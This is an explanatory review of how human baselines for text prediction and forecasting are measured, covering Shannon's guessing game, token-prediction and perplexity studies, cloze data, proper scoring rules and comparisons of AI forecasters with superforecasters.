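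The upper bound is also a kind of human score, in which the guesser only ranks the candidates and a hypothetical statistician supplies the probabilities. If the statistician always gives the first guess a probability of 0.80, the second 0.10, and the third and fourth 0.05 each, the log loss is 1.02 bits, which equals the upper bound.

The lower bound is less secure, because Shannon proved it only for an ideal guesser who names letters in order of their true probability. Rough calculations led him to think it also held for his human data. With 100 letters of context, his lower and upper bounds were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter.

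### Bets and crowds

A ranking doesn't show how sure someone is. A reader may be almost certain of the letter after "q" and have only a slight preference at the start of a new word, but a correct first guess counts the same in both cases. So Cover and King (1978) had people bet. At each step, participants divided all their money among the 27 symbols, and the stake on the right symbol paid 27 times its value. Someone who always puts half their money on the right symbol multiplies their money by 13.5 each time. Their log loss is log₂ 27 − log₂ 13.5, or 1 bit.

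Twelve people bet on 75 characters from the same biography, and their individual scores ranged from 1.29 to 1.90 bits. Kontoyiannis (1996), in *The Complexity and Entropy of Literary Styles*, reports that Cover and King combined these results into an estimate of 1.25 to 1.35 bits. Most of the twelve did worse than this pooled estimate, some by a wide margin.

All 75 characters came from a single sentence, and Kontoyiannis asked how typical it was. He used a computer method to estimate the entropy of five 75-character passages from Jane Austen and got values from 1.25 to 1.84 bits. If sentences differ about as much as people do, a baseline needs many sentences as well as many people. Cover and King's other experiment used a 220-character passage but had only two participants, who scored 1.26 and 1.30.

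Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii (2019), in *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment Using Mechanical Turk*, wanted a larger sample. They first tried the betting method, but most people gave up because every letter required odds on 27 symbols. They then returned to Shannon's method of repeated guesses and collected 172,954 predictions from 683 crowd workers on 225 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*.

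Ren and colleagues' headline estimate is 1.22 bits per letter, but it comes from the 1,000 sessions in which people needed the fewest guesses. All sessions together give about 1.41. Selecting the best sessions makes sense for estimating the entropy of English, which depends on the best possible prediction. As a human baseline, though, 1.41 is closer to the typical worker's performance. The lower figure is probably also partly due to luck, because they chose the sessions using the same guesses they then scored.

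They also found that small samples make people look better than they are. When they drew 100 sessions at random, the estimate averaged 1.34 bits and usually fell between 1.12 and 1.47. With 1,000 sessions it averaged 1.41. Letters that take 15 or 20 guesses add most to the loss, but they are rare, so a small sample misses many of them. Shannon had only 100 observations for each length of context, so his upper bound may be too low for the same reason.

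Ren and colleagues could not check how well the workers knew English or stop them from searching for a sentence online. They also allowed only as many guesses for each sentence as it had characters. Poor guessers ran out sooner, so the data for later letters come disproportionately from people who were doing well.

They compare their result with a language model that had reached 1.08 bits on Wikipedia text, and suggest that people may be unable to beat computers at this game. But the model had several hundred characters of context, while their human estimate used up to 70. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) measured how a model's loss changes with the amount of context. At 100 characters, four models had losses within Shannon's bounds, and the losses kept falling as the context grew to about 10,000 characters. A model that sees a whole article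 therefore has an advantage over a person who sees two lines of it, even if both are equally good at prediction.

### Guessing tokens

Shlegeris and colleagues adapted the game from letters to tokens. Their study appeared in 2022 and was revised in 2024. The strongest model they tested was GPT-3, from 2020, so the models are now old, but the methods are still worth knowing in detail because they show most of the difficulties in building this baseline.

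In the first experiment, 60 people used a website to guess the next token in random passages of web text. After each guess, they saw the correct token and moved on to the next. They were staff or advisers of the researchers' lab, or members of a Facebook group called Bountied Rationality, and earned $30 an hour. The site rejected any entry that wasn't a token. Participants couldn't enter line breaks or other invisible tokens, so the researchers left those out of the analysis.

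People averaged 29% top-1 accuracy over 18,530 guesses, and GPT-3 got 56%. GPT-Neo-125M, which has about a thousandth as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as GPT-3, also beat every person. These scores aren't comparable to the 80% that Shannon's subject achieved when guessing letters. Most letters in the middle of a word are easy to guess, and the subject erred mainly at the beginnings of words and syllables, which is where a new token usually begins.

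Familiarity with the test passages doesn't seem to explain the models' lead. Some of the web text may have been in their training data, but when the researchers checked for an effect, GPT-Neo-1.3B's accuracy was 54.5% on text it had trained on and 54.7% on text it hadn't.

Seven people made more than 500 guesses each and scored between 26% and 32%, about the same as everyone else. This suggests that practice helped little, but a learning curve would be better evidence. Each score covers all of a person's guesses, so someone who improved steadily from 25% to 33% would score 29% and not stand out. The amount of practice is also uncertain. Shlegeris and colleagues say in one place that 500 guesses took roughly five hours and in another that people had practised for one to two hours.

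None of the players had studied how GPT-2 splits text into tokens. To see how much this mattered, the researchers rescored everyone on tokens that are complete words, which make up 62% of the text. The gap between people and models shrank considerably, so tokenisation may explain part of the original gap. But the filter also removed many rare names, about which models hold far more information than people do, and the researchers couldn't separate the two explanations.

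They also cite a 2022 study by Goldstein and colleagues in which 50 people's combined guesses at the next word in a podcast transcript were right 28% of the time, compared with 36% for GPT-2. Human accuracy was almost the same as on web text.

### Turning comparisons into a perplexity

In the second experiment, Shlegeris and colleagues tried to estimate human perplexity. Asking people for the probability of the true token would give away the answer, so they showed people up to 120 tokens of text and two candidates for the next token, one real and one generated by GPT-2 small. They then asked how likely the first candidate was to be the real one.

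This example uses an invented vocabulary of three words to show how to calculate a perplexity from such answers. The text is "The cat sat on the", and the next word is *mat*. A reader thinks *floor* is half as likely as *mat*, and *sofa* a quarter as likely.

1. **Add up the ratios.** Let h(y) be the probability the reader gives to the true word y, and r(x, y) = h(x)/h(y) the ratio for any other word x. All the probabilities sum to 1, so the ratios sum to 1/h(y). Here they are 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75, so the reader gives *mat* a probability of 1/1.75, or 57%.

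2. **Sample the candidates.** A real vocabulary would need some 50,000 ratios per token. The researchers used importance sampling, which means drawing a few candidates from a model and correcting for how often the model produces each one. If g(x) is GPT-2's probability for x, and n is the number of draws, then

   1/h(y) ≈ (1/n) Σ r(x, y)/g(x).

Suppose GPT-2 gives *mat* a probability of 0.8 and the other two words 0.1 each, and ten draws produce *mat* eight times and the others once each. The average is (8 × 1/0.8 + 0.5/0.1 + 0.25/0.1)/10 = 1.75, the same as before. When GPT-2 drew the true token, the website automatically filled in a ratio of 1.

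3. **Average over texts.** The log loss is the average of log₂(1/h(y)) over all the texts. For this text it is log₂ 1.75, or 0.81 bits. The researchers actually estimated the difference between this loss and GPT-2's known loss, because the difference varies less from one set of draws to another.

A weakness of this method is that a clever player can exploit knowing that one candidate comes from GPT-2. In the example, GPT-2 generates *mat* eight times as often as *floor*. A player who sees the two together should reason that GPT-2 was unlikely to produce *floor*, so *floor* is probably the real word. Although the player thinks *mat* is twice as likely to follow the text, the chance that *mat* is real is (2 × 0.1)/(2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.8), or 20%.

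Shlegeris and colleagues removed this incentive by weighting the reward. If p is the player's stated probability for x, the player earns g(x) log p when x is real and g(y) log(1 − p) when y is real. In the example, the expected reward is

0.2 × 0.8 × log p + 0.8 × 0.1 × log(1 − p) = 0.16 log p + 0.08 log(1 − p),

which is highest at p = 0.16/0.24, or 67%. That is the two-to-one ratio the researchers wanted. The weights cancel out GPT-2's habits, so players do best by ignoring where the candidates came from. The website told them to play as though the false candidate had been picked at random from all other tokens. It also shifted the reward so that answering 50% earned nothing.

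Fifty-four people took part and were paid $15 per set of 120 rounds. Nineteen finished a first set of 40 questions and 11 finished a second set of 80, for a total of 1,640 comparisons. At least 24 people therefore finished neither set, and if those who found the scoring confusing were more likely to leave, the remaining players were better than average. The calculation also assumes that everyone has the same probabilities for a given text, so the result describes a composite reader rather than any one participant.

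To make the comparison fair, the researchers estimated the models' perplexity with the same questions and formula they used for people. People did worse than GPT-2 small. Repeating the analysis with random halves of the players gave the same result, so it wasn't due to a few bad players.

### What the two tests measured besides prediction

The human perplexity could be wrong in either direction. Ten draws will often miss a word that the reader considers plausible. In the example, they have a 35% chance of missing *sofa*, and without it the method overestimates the reader's probability for *mat*, which makes people look better at the task than they are. When the researchers tested the method on models whose true loss they knew, with about 40 candidates per text, the estimated loss was up to half a bit too low. The human data had only about 10 candidates per text, so the error there may have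 been larger.

The answer format puts people at a disadvantage. Players could choose only 1%, 99% or a multiple of ten in between. Suppose GPT-2 draws a token that it gives a probability of 0.001 and that the player considers impossible. The lowest permitted answer still implies a ratio of 1/99, which becomes about 10 when divided by 0.001. If this draw replaces one of the eight *mat* draws, the estimated probability of *mat* falls to 38%, whereas an answer of zero would have given 62%. GPT-2 rarely draws any particular one of these tokens, but there are thousands of them.

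Shlegeris and colleagues also calculated how the models would score if they had to pick from the same 11 answers. Coarser rounding made the models' scores much worse but people's only slightly worse. The most likely explanation is that the fine differences between people's answers contained little information. The researchers attribute part of the high human perplexity to poor calibration.

| Test | Result | Depends on calibration | Depends on knowing tokens |
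|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1, all tokens | People 29%, GPT-3 56% | No | Yes |
| Top-1, whole words | Much smaller gap | No | Little |
| Perplexity, all tokens | People worse than GPT-2 small | Yes | Yes |
| Perplexity, whole words | Same conclusion | Yes | Little |

The top-1 result on whole words is the best evidence about prediction itself because it depends least on the other two skills. The perplexity test shows that people are worse than a small model at stating calibrated odds between two tokens. It doesn't provide a trustworthy figure for human perplexity, which Shlegeris and colleagues say they have no precise way to measure.

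People write more coherently than GPT-2 did, but they are worse than it was at predicting the next token. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one good continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones.

Memory also helps the models. As Oh and Linzen point out, a reader can predict the last word of "Elvis Presley was born in the city of Tupelo" only by knowing the fact. An English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by the age of 12, whereas Llama 3 was trained on up to 15 trillion. Models also have access to the exact wording of earlier text. When a passage repeats, they predict the second occurrence almost perfectly, and people don't. Reporting the baseline separately for names, repeated phrases and other words would show how much of the gap comes from memory.

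### Where the human perplexity of 12 came from

The human perplexity of 12 that Omohundro quoted in 2020 came from Shen, Oualil and colleagues' 2017 paper, *Estimation of gap between current language models and human performance*. They gave language models the first eight words of 400 newspaper sentences and had each model finish them by adding the most probable word at every step. Then 288 people rated the results, mixed with the original sentences, from "clearly unhuman" to "clearly human". A model's score was its number of "clearly human" ratings divided by its number of "clearly unhuman" ones.

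The best model had a perplexity of 33.6 and a score of 3.51, while the real sentences scored 7.95. Shen and colleagues extended the cubic curve beyond the models' results, and it reaches 7.95 at a perplexity of 12. They described that perplexity as belonging to a future model that could pass their test, though their results table labels the row "Human (estimated)".

Nobody in the study predicted a word, so the perplexity of 12 doesn't measure human prediction. It isn't a safe estimate for a future model either. The curve fits the existing models well, but there are no data between 33.6 and 12, and scores vary widely among the models closest to that gap. One model with a perplexity of 35.9 scored 1.54, while another with a worse perplexity of 39.8 scored 2.91. A program could also write convincing sentences and still assign low probabilities to the words a reporter actually chose.

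Shen and colleagues cited Shannon's lower bound as support, putting it at 0.648 bits per letter. With 5.5 letters per word, this gives a per-word perplexity of 2^(0.648 × 5.5), or 11.8. But the lower bound limits how well a perfect predictor could do and doesn't measure how well Shannon's subject predicted. The same calculation with his upper bound of 1.3 bits per letter gives a per-word perplexity of about 142.

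After Omohundro compared the estimated human perplexity of 12 with GPT-3's, commenters in the LessWrong discussion *Where is human level on text prediction? (GPTs task)* noticed that the two numbers came from different collections of text. One commenter still believed, wrongly, that GPT-3 was well short of people, and projected that a model that matched them would need 2.2 million times as much computing power and might arrive in 2027 or 2038, depending on the method.

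OpenAI's estimate of human performance on LAMBADA, a test of guessing single words that depend on a broad context, has even less support. OpenAI put human perplexity at about 1 to 2 but gave no source. Shlegeris and colleagues suspect this was an educated guess based on how the designers built the test.

### Cloze probability and its resolution

The cloze task seems like an easier way to get human probabilities, because each person supplies only one word, but the number of respondents limits how small a difference in probability it can measure. With 40 respondents, the smallest probability above zero is 1/40, which corresponds to a log loss of log₂ 40, or 5.3 bits. A word that nobody supplies has a probability of zero and an infinite loss. A language model can assign one word a probability of one in ten thousand and another a probability of one in a million.

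Adding respondents helps only slowly. If each person has a 1% chance of supplying a certain word, there is a 67% chance that none of 40 people will supply it, and a 37% chance that none of 100 will. Oh and Linzen estimate that telling apart two unlikely words, such as *banana* and *cassowary* after "I purchased a", would take many millions of participants. *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) likewise concludes that cloze tasks can't reliably estimate low probabilities from finite samples.

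Researchers usually deal with the zeros by smoothing, which gives every word at least a small probability. Nair and Oh used the formula (C + 1)/(N + V), where C is the number of people who supplied the word, N is the number of respondents and V is a constant. They tried values of V from 50 to 2,000, with similar results, and settled on 200. With 40 respondents, a word that nobody supplied has a log loss of log₂ 240, or 7.9 bits. The loss would be 6.5 bits if V were 50 and 11 bits if V were 2,000. Even a word that all 40 people supplied gets a probability of only 41/240, or 17%. This does no harm in their study, which used the numbers to predict reading times. But a human log loss calculated this way would depend on the choice of V as well as on people's responses.

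GPT-2's probabilities predicted reading times better than cloze probabilities did on four of Nair and Oh's six measures. In their best experiment, the researchers drew as many words from GPT-2 as there were human responses, about 40 per word in one collection of texts and 80 to 90 in the others, and calculated its probabilities from those counts. GPT-2's advantage disappeared. Merging words with similar meanings, such as *couch* and *sofa*, or restricting the model to common words also weakened its predictions, so the finer resolution of its probabilities was only part of the explanation. Any comparison of cloze data with a model should include a sample from the model that matches the number of human responses.

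Larger models match people's guesses better. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* compared models of up to 2.8 billion parameters with at least 100 human responses to each of 3,085 sentence beginnings. The larger models ranked the human answers more accurately and chose words closer to them in meaning. But the best-matching model gave a probability of only about 25% to words that three quarters of people supplied. *The human unlikeness of neural language models in next-word prediction* (Jacobs and McCarthy, 2020) had found the same shortfall in earlier models.

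The shortfall need not be the model's mistake. Wagner and Abend (2026), in *Express Your Doubts*, distinguish estimating a distribution from giving the single best answer. Cloze probabilities measure how often people write each word, which may be quite different from how likely each person thinks it is. Suppose every reader believes that *hive* has a 60% chance and *nest* 40%, and everyone writes the likelier word. The cloze probability of *hive* is then 100%, so a model that assigns it 60% matches every reader's belief but not the cloze data.

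Reading times show the opposite trend, with larger models matching people less well. *On the scaling relationship* suggests that people may rely more on meaning when they complete a sentence and more on local word patterns when they read. Whether larger models are more human-like therefore depends on which human behaviour the researcher measures.

### A recommended design

Suppose a researcher wants to test whether a model predicts the next word of ordinary prose better than fluent adult readers who have practised the task. The following design avoids most of the problems above.

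The researcher commissions 400 unpublished passages in several genres and picks one target word at random from each. Unpublished text can't be in the model's training data, and participants can't search for it. Participants and the model see the same 100 words before the target.

Participants and the model both predict whole words, so participants don't have to learn tokenisation. The model's probability for a word is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, including the space or punctuation mark that ends the word. Without that ending, the probability of "car" would include cases where the text continues as "carpet". To support a claim about tokens, the comparison would have to use tokens, and participants would have to learn how the text splits into them.

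**Model.** A base model is the natural choice because its token probabilities estimate how a text will continue. Wagner and Abend explain that they no longer do so after later training rewards the model for good answers. Researchers can still test a chat model by having it name its guesses, as people do.

Participants make up to five guesses per word and learn after each guess whether it was right. They earn a bonus for each correct first guess and a smaller one for each correct later guess. They practise on separate passages until the group stops improving, and the researcher includes a few obvious words to check that everyone understands the task. The researcher publishes the learning curve, along with first-attempt and final scores.

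Forty readers each see 100 of the 400 passages, so ten people attempt every word. If readers' scores have a standard deviation of 7 points and word difficulty has a standard deviation of 35, the standard error of average top-1 accuracy is √(7²/40 + 35²/400), or about 2.1 points. Doubling the number of readers would reduce it only to 1.9, while doubling the number of words would reduce it to 1.7.

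The main result is the average reader's top-1 accuracy, compared with the model's on the same words. The researcher reports the pooled score separately, along with results for names, repeated words and all other words.

Shannon's method can also provide a log loss without asking readers for probabilities. The researcher uses the practice data to find how often the first guess is right, how often the second is, and so on, then uses these shares as probabilities in the test. Suppose they are 35%, 10%, 5%, 3% and 2% for the five guesses. The remaining 45% is distributed using a list of word frequencies, so that words the reader didn't guess also get a probability. If the test shares are the same and missed words have an average log loss of 10 bits under the list alone, the human log loss is about 6.4 bits per word, a perplexity of roughly 82.

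About 5 of the 6.4 bits come from the missed words, where the score depends mostly on the frequency list. The researcher should therefore score the model's first five guesses the same way, using the model's own shares from the practice passages, and compare that result with the human one. The researcher can also report the model's ordinary log loss to show how much information the five-guess format loses.

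Calibration needs a separate experiment because most people won't tolerate long betting sessions. A smaller group of trained, well-paid participants could bet on a subset of the words. The researcher would use half of their answers to learn how often they are right at each stated probability, then correct the other half accordingly. If the correction removes most of the gap between people and the model, the participants mainly had trouble stating probabilities. If the gap remains, they were probably worse at predicting the words.

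## Worked case: estimating probabilities

People can show what they know by guessing the next word, without saying how sure they are. Forecasting requires them to state a probability, which they seldom have to do in ordinary life because "probably" is precise enough.

### What goes wrong when people state a number

Most people round probabilities to a multiple of five or ten. Rounding 73% to 70% barely affects their score, but rounding 1% to 0% makes their log loss infinite if the event happens.

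An answer of 50% can mean either that the person thinks the event is as likely as not or that they have no idea. Someone who knows nothing about a country may say 50% when asked whether its parliament will dissolve itself this month. Parliaments rarely do that in any given month, so 2% would be a better guess.

People also tend to overestimate the chance of unlikely events. If someone gives a 5% chance to each of a hundred events that each have a 1% chance, they expect about five to happen, but on average only one does. Some participants misread the scale. Someone who is 80% sure that it won't rain may type 80 into a box that asks for the chance of rain.

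These errors lower the scores of people who may know the subject well. A researcher can detect some of them with questions that supply all the information needed to answer. For example, if a bag holds seven red balls and three blue ones, the chance of drawing a red ball is 70%. A participant who says 50% has trouble with the scale, the instructions or the incentives, which more knowledge wouldn't fix.

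### Scores that reward honest answers

A scoring rule turns a stated probability and an outcome into a number. It is proper if people get their best expected score by stating what they believe, and strictly proper if every other answer does worse. The two most common rules are both strictly proper. If q is the stated probability that an event will happen, and o is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, then

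Brier score = (q − o)²

log loss = −log₂ q if the event happens, −log₂(1 − q) if it doesn't.

Lower is better for both. Someone who always says 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 and a log loss of 1 bit.

To see why the Brier score is proper, suppose someone believes that the event has probability p. Their expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term on the right doesn't depend on q, and the second is zero only when q = p. The expected log loss is −p log₂ q − (1 − p) log₂(1 − q). It falls as q rises towards p and increases beyond it, so its minimum is also at q = p.

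The table gives the expected scores of someone who believes an event has a probability of 0.7. The last column uses the distance between the stated probability and the outcome as the score, a rule that looks natural but isn't proper.

| Stated probability | Brier score | Log loss (bits) | Distance from outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.88 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 1.10 | 0.34 |
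| 1.0 | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 |

A participant who believes an event has a 70% chance and honestly reports 0.7 has an expected log loss of 0.7 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 1.74 = 0.88 bits. Reporting 0.9 raises this to 0.7 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 3.32 = 1.10 bits, which is worse than reporting 0.5. Under the distance rule, which scores the absolute difference between the report and the outcome, participants do best by claiming certainty, so a researcher who used it would teach them to exaggerate.

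Both proper rules reward forecasters for distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones, as well as for calibration. Suppose it rains on half of all days. A forecaster who says 50% every day is perfectly calibrated but useless, because the forecasts don't separate wet days from dry ones. Their Brier score is 0.25. Another forecaster says 80% on half the days and 20% on the rest, and it rains on 80% of the first group and 20% of the second. This forecaster is equally well calibrated but gets a better (lower) score of 0.16.

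### How the guarantee breaks

A proper scoring rule guarantees honesty only from people who want the best expected score and understand how to get it. Suppose a researcher pays $10 × (1 − Brier score). Someone who believes an event is 70% likely and says so gets $9.10 if it happens and $5.10 if it doesn't, while answering 50% pays $7.50 either way. A cautious person may accept a slightly lower average for a safer payment. If the value they place on money grows with its square root, their best answer is about 65%.

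Contests for rank have the opposite effect, encouraging people to report more confidence than they have. Suppose 100 people forecast five unrelated events, all believe that each event has a 70% chance, and only the best Brier score wins a prize. If everyone is honest, they all tie, and a random draw gives each a 1% chance of the prize. If one person instead says 100% for all five events, that person wins outright whenever all five happen, which is 17% of the time.

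To solve the problem of caution, Hossain and Okui (2013) proposed in *The Binarized Scoring Rule* paying people with a chance of a fixed prize, so that a better score makes the prize more likely instead of larger. Because only two payments are possible, cautious people and gamblers both do best by maximising their chance of winning the prize, which they do by answering honestly.

Many people given this rule still don't answer honestly. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested it on University of Pittsburgh undergraduates. In each of ten rounds, the screen showed the chance that the computer would select a red urn instead of a blue one, such as 3 in 10. Participants first had to state the chance that the urn was red, with no further evidence, so the correct answer was the chance shown on the screen. Their answer determined their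 chance of winning $8.

All groups were told that honest answers gave them the best chance of the prize. One group also saw exactly how each answer would affect that chance. In this group, 41.5% of first answers differed from the number on the screen, compared with 21.7% in a group that didn't see these details. When the true chance was 50%, the two groups made about the same number of false reports. At other values, the rates were 52.8% with the details and 20.3% without them, and the false reports in the group that saw the details tended to move towards 50%.

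The numbers on the screen may explain why. When the true chance of red is 80%, an honest answer gives a 96% chance of the prize if the urn is red and 36% if it is blue, or 84% overall. Answering 70% changes these to 91% and 51%, or 83% overall. This lowers the overall chance by one percentage point but raises the chance by 15 points if the urn is blue. One participant wrote that they stayed at 50% "because you get a 75 percent chance of getting the $8 anyways".

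A third group had the full details plus a calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning. This group's rate of false reports was 32.5%, so difficulty with the arithmetic probably explains part of the effect. A fourth group learned about the incentives from the results of each round, and its rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* confirms the pull towards the centre, but uses the original data rather than new participants.

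The distortion can change a study's conclusion. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on gender and competition. When participants were not given the incentive details, the study replicated the original findings that men were more overconfident than women and that this helped explain why men entered more tournaments. Both findings disappeared when participants were given the details.

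Paying for accuracy can still improve answers. Danz and colleagues cite earlier studies in which proper rules produced better answers than improper ones, and both did better than no incentive. But *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* describes a later online comparison by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, in which elaborate rules didn't always produce better data than simply asking people. The safest approach is to use a proper rule, tell participants that honesty gives them the best chance of the prize, and offer the formula to anyone who wants it. In the group that wasn't given the details, only one of the 60 people asked for the formula.

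### Training people to use the scale

The best evidence that training helps comes from a geopolitical forecasting tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran from 2011 to 2015. Mellers and colleagues (2014) reported on its first two years in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*. They randomly assigned volunteers to training in probability, training in thinking through scenarios, or no training. They also varied whether people worked alone, alone but with access to other people's forecasts, or in teams. After the first year, they put the top 2% of forecasters, whom they called superforecasters, into elite teams.

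The probability training taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and watch for common biases. Training, teamwork and membership of an elite team were each associated with better calibration and a better ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Chang and colleagues (2016) analysed all four years and found that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6% to 11%. A 10% improvement would lower a score of 0.20 to 0.18.

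This is a worthwhile gain for an hour's work, so a baseline from untrained people probably understates what the same people could do. But superforecasters differ from the public in more than training, because they had a year's practice and capable teammates, and the researchers selected them for accuracy.

Practice on real forecasts is slow because people may wait months to learn the outcome. Quiz questions give faster feedback, but people need many of them. If someone says 70% on 20 questions and gets 12 right, or 60%, the standard error is about 10 points, so the result could easily be due to chance. With 100 questions, the standard error falls to about 4.6 points, so 60 correct answers would be fairly good evidence of overconfidence. Quizzes also test memory more than foresight, so someone who becomes well calibrated on them may still be overconfident about the future.

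### ForecastBench's two human groups

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with two groups of people on the same 200 questions about the future. Nobody knew the answers yet, so no model could have learned them in training. Some questions came from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The others, such as whether the number of protests in a country would rise by at least 10%, came from databases.

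The public baseline came from 500 people recruited through Prolific and Facebook. In a one-hour survey, each answered 20 questions and explained every forecast, so they had about three minutes per question. The other baseline came from 39 superforecasters, who had nine days. They first worked alone on 20 questions each. From about halfway through, they could see each other's forecasts, discuss them and answer more questions.

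Both human scores use the group's median forecast for each question, taken from an average of 49 members of the public or 8 superforecasters. The superforecasters' median had a Brier score of 0.096, and the public's had 0.121. Skill probably accounts for much of this difference, but the superforecasters also had more time and helped each other.

Researchers gave the models their questions 24 hours before the deadline and tested the models with and without news articles. For the market questions, some models also received the current market forecast. The best of these, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122, about the same as the public. The best model without market forecasts scored 0.136. The researchers didn't give people these forecasts, but those who could search the web could presumably find them.

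Until the answer to a market question is known, Karger and colleagues score each forecast by how far it is from the latest market forecast, so a model that copies the market will usually score well even if the market is wrong.

A reader of a later update, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, objected that it compared one model with the median of a crowd. The reader suggested comparing one model with one superforecaster, or a crowd of models with a crowd of superforecasters. The objection is sound if the claim is about individual skill, but the team's median is the right baseline for deciding whether to replace a forecasting team with a model.

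### Who is ahead in late 2026

Models have since overtaken the public. In that update, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the public median had fallen from second place to 22nd. Superforecasters were still ahead, at 0.081 against 0.101 for the best model. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems' scores were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median. The top system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above that median on market questions. Cassi's system combines forecasts from several models, so this comparison is between two pooled scores.

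"Indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". Cassi's p-value of 0.41 is consistent with equal accuracy, but also with a modest gap in either direction. The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024 and newer systems answered different questions, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

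Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts and so has an interest in the result, rejected the claim in *Not So Fast*, objecting that the superforecasters worked "largely alone" and with little chance to update. "Largely alone" is an overstatement, since they spent roughly half the study in a group stage, but a nine-day exercise does leave out the months of updating that forecasters do on a long question. Good Judgment also reports that one earlier model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was shown, which suggests the model mostly copied them.

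A superforecaster quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* raised the problem of repeated testing, which is that if enough systems are tested, one will eventually beat a fixed human score by luck. If 20 systems are all slightly worse than people and each has a 5% chance of appearing better, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. Early leads can also disappear. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard in March 2026, but only one still did in April, after more questions had resolved. By July, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on that leaderboard, which is harder to explain by luck.

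Copying the market price is a useful extra baseline because it takes no skill. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench did worse than the price they were given. After a correction for the number of tests, none clearly beat it, including Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median. A system described as being as good as superforecasters on these questions may therefore be only about as good as the market.

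The forecasting platform Metaculus keeps its human baseline up to date by having ten professional forecasters, its Pros, answer some of the same new questions as the bots each season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the latest results, from 1 December 2026. The Pros' pooled forecasts beat those of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which is far from statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20 points. Yet when Wilson ranked the Pros and bots individually, four of the ten Pros beat every bot.

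The individual ranking favoured the Pros even more in spring 2026, when nine of ten beat every bot although the teams were close. This is partly because pooling helped the bots. Metaculus found that the top bot alone trailed the Pro team by 4.5 points, while teams of two to ten bots trailed by about 2. The ranking also used total scores, which penalise missed questions. One bot ranked 15th after answering 71 of the 99 questions, but its average score would have put it fifth. Metaculus considers the team comparison more rigorous because luck has more influence on a ranking of many individuals.

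| People | Their score | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, 2024 | Pooled | Best models since | Models ahead |
| Superforecasters, 2024 | Pooled | Best systems, July 2026 | No clear difference |
| Metaculus Pros, summer 2026 | Pooled | Ten best bots, pooled | No clear difference |
| Metaculus Pros, summer 2026 | Individual | Individual bots | Four of ten Pros beat every bot |
| Entrants in an open contest, August 2026 | Individual | Individual bots | A bot in first place |

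The last row is from *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville works with a company that enters bots in such contests. Bots held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup at that point.

The evidence suggests that the best AI systems forecast better than the public and about as well as pooled experts on short-term questions, but it doesn't yet support the claim that they forecast better than every expert.

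### Adding an optimal player

A human baseline shows whether a model does better than people, but not whether either does well. For some tasks, researchers can calculate the best possible performance and use it as a second reference. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) does this with a four-button game. One button, chosen at random, shows red 90% of the time, and the others show red half the time. The player presses buttons between 2 and 15 times, with some buttons unavailable on each turn, and then says which one favours red.

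A perfect player updates the probabilities after each press. Each button starts at 25%. If button A shows red, the chance that it is the special one rises to

(0.25 × 0.9)/(0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 37.5%.

If it shows green, the chance falls to about 6%. The researchers calculated that the best strategy is always to press the most likely button available, then name the most likely one at the end. A player who does this wins 67.8% of games on average. The win rate ranges from 41.7% with two presses to 83.4% with fifteen.

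Fifty people played in a live one-hour competition, and 46 completed all 100 games. They won about 61%. Random guessing wins 25%, so people achieved about 84% of the possible improvement over chance. The models received the same instructions in text form, and the best of them did about as well as people. Eight models played with both low and extended reasoning, which differ in how much text a model generates before answering.

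The researchers also used the perfect player to separate two kinds of mistake. They calculated how often a perfect player would have won with the evidence each player had collected. Any shortfall from 67.8% was due to pressing the wrong buttons, and any further shortfall in the player's own win rate came from drawing the wrong conclusion.

| | Lost by choosing buttons badly | Lost by drawing the wrong conclusion |
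|---|---|---|
| People | 1.5 points | 5.8 points |
| Models with extended reasoning, average | 5.1 points | 2.9 points |

People and these models had similar overall scores, but people were better at collecting evidence and the models were better at interpreting it. Extended reasoning reduced the loss from interpreting evidence by 10.9 points on average, but the loss from collecting it by only 3.0. Someone comparing only win rates would have missed this and might have wrongly concluded that the models play as people do.

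In one game, button C had shown red on five of seven presses and button A on three of four. A model using low reasoning chose C, which had more reds, but with extended reasoning it correctly chose A. Given all the evidence, the chance of being right was about 44% for A and 29% for C, because two greens are strong evidence against a button that should rarely show green. Even A was more likely to be wrong than right, so a single outcome is poor evidence of how well someone reasoned.

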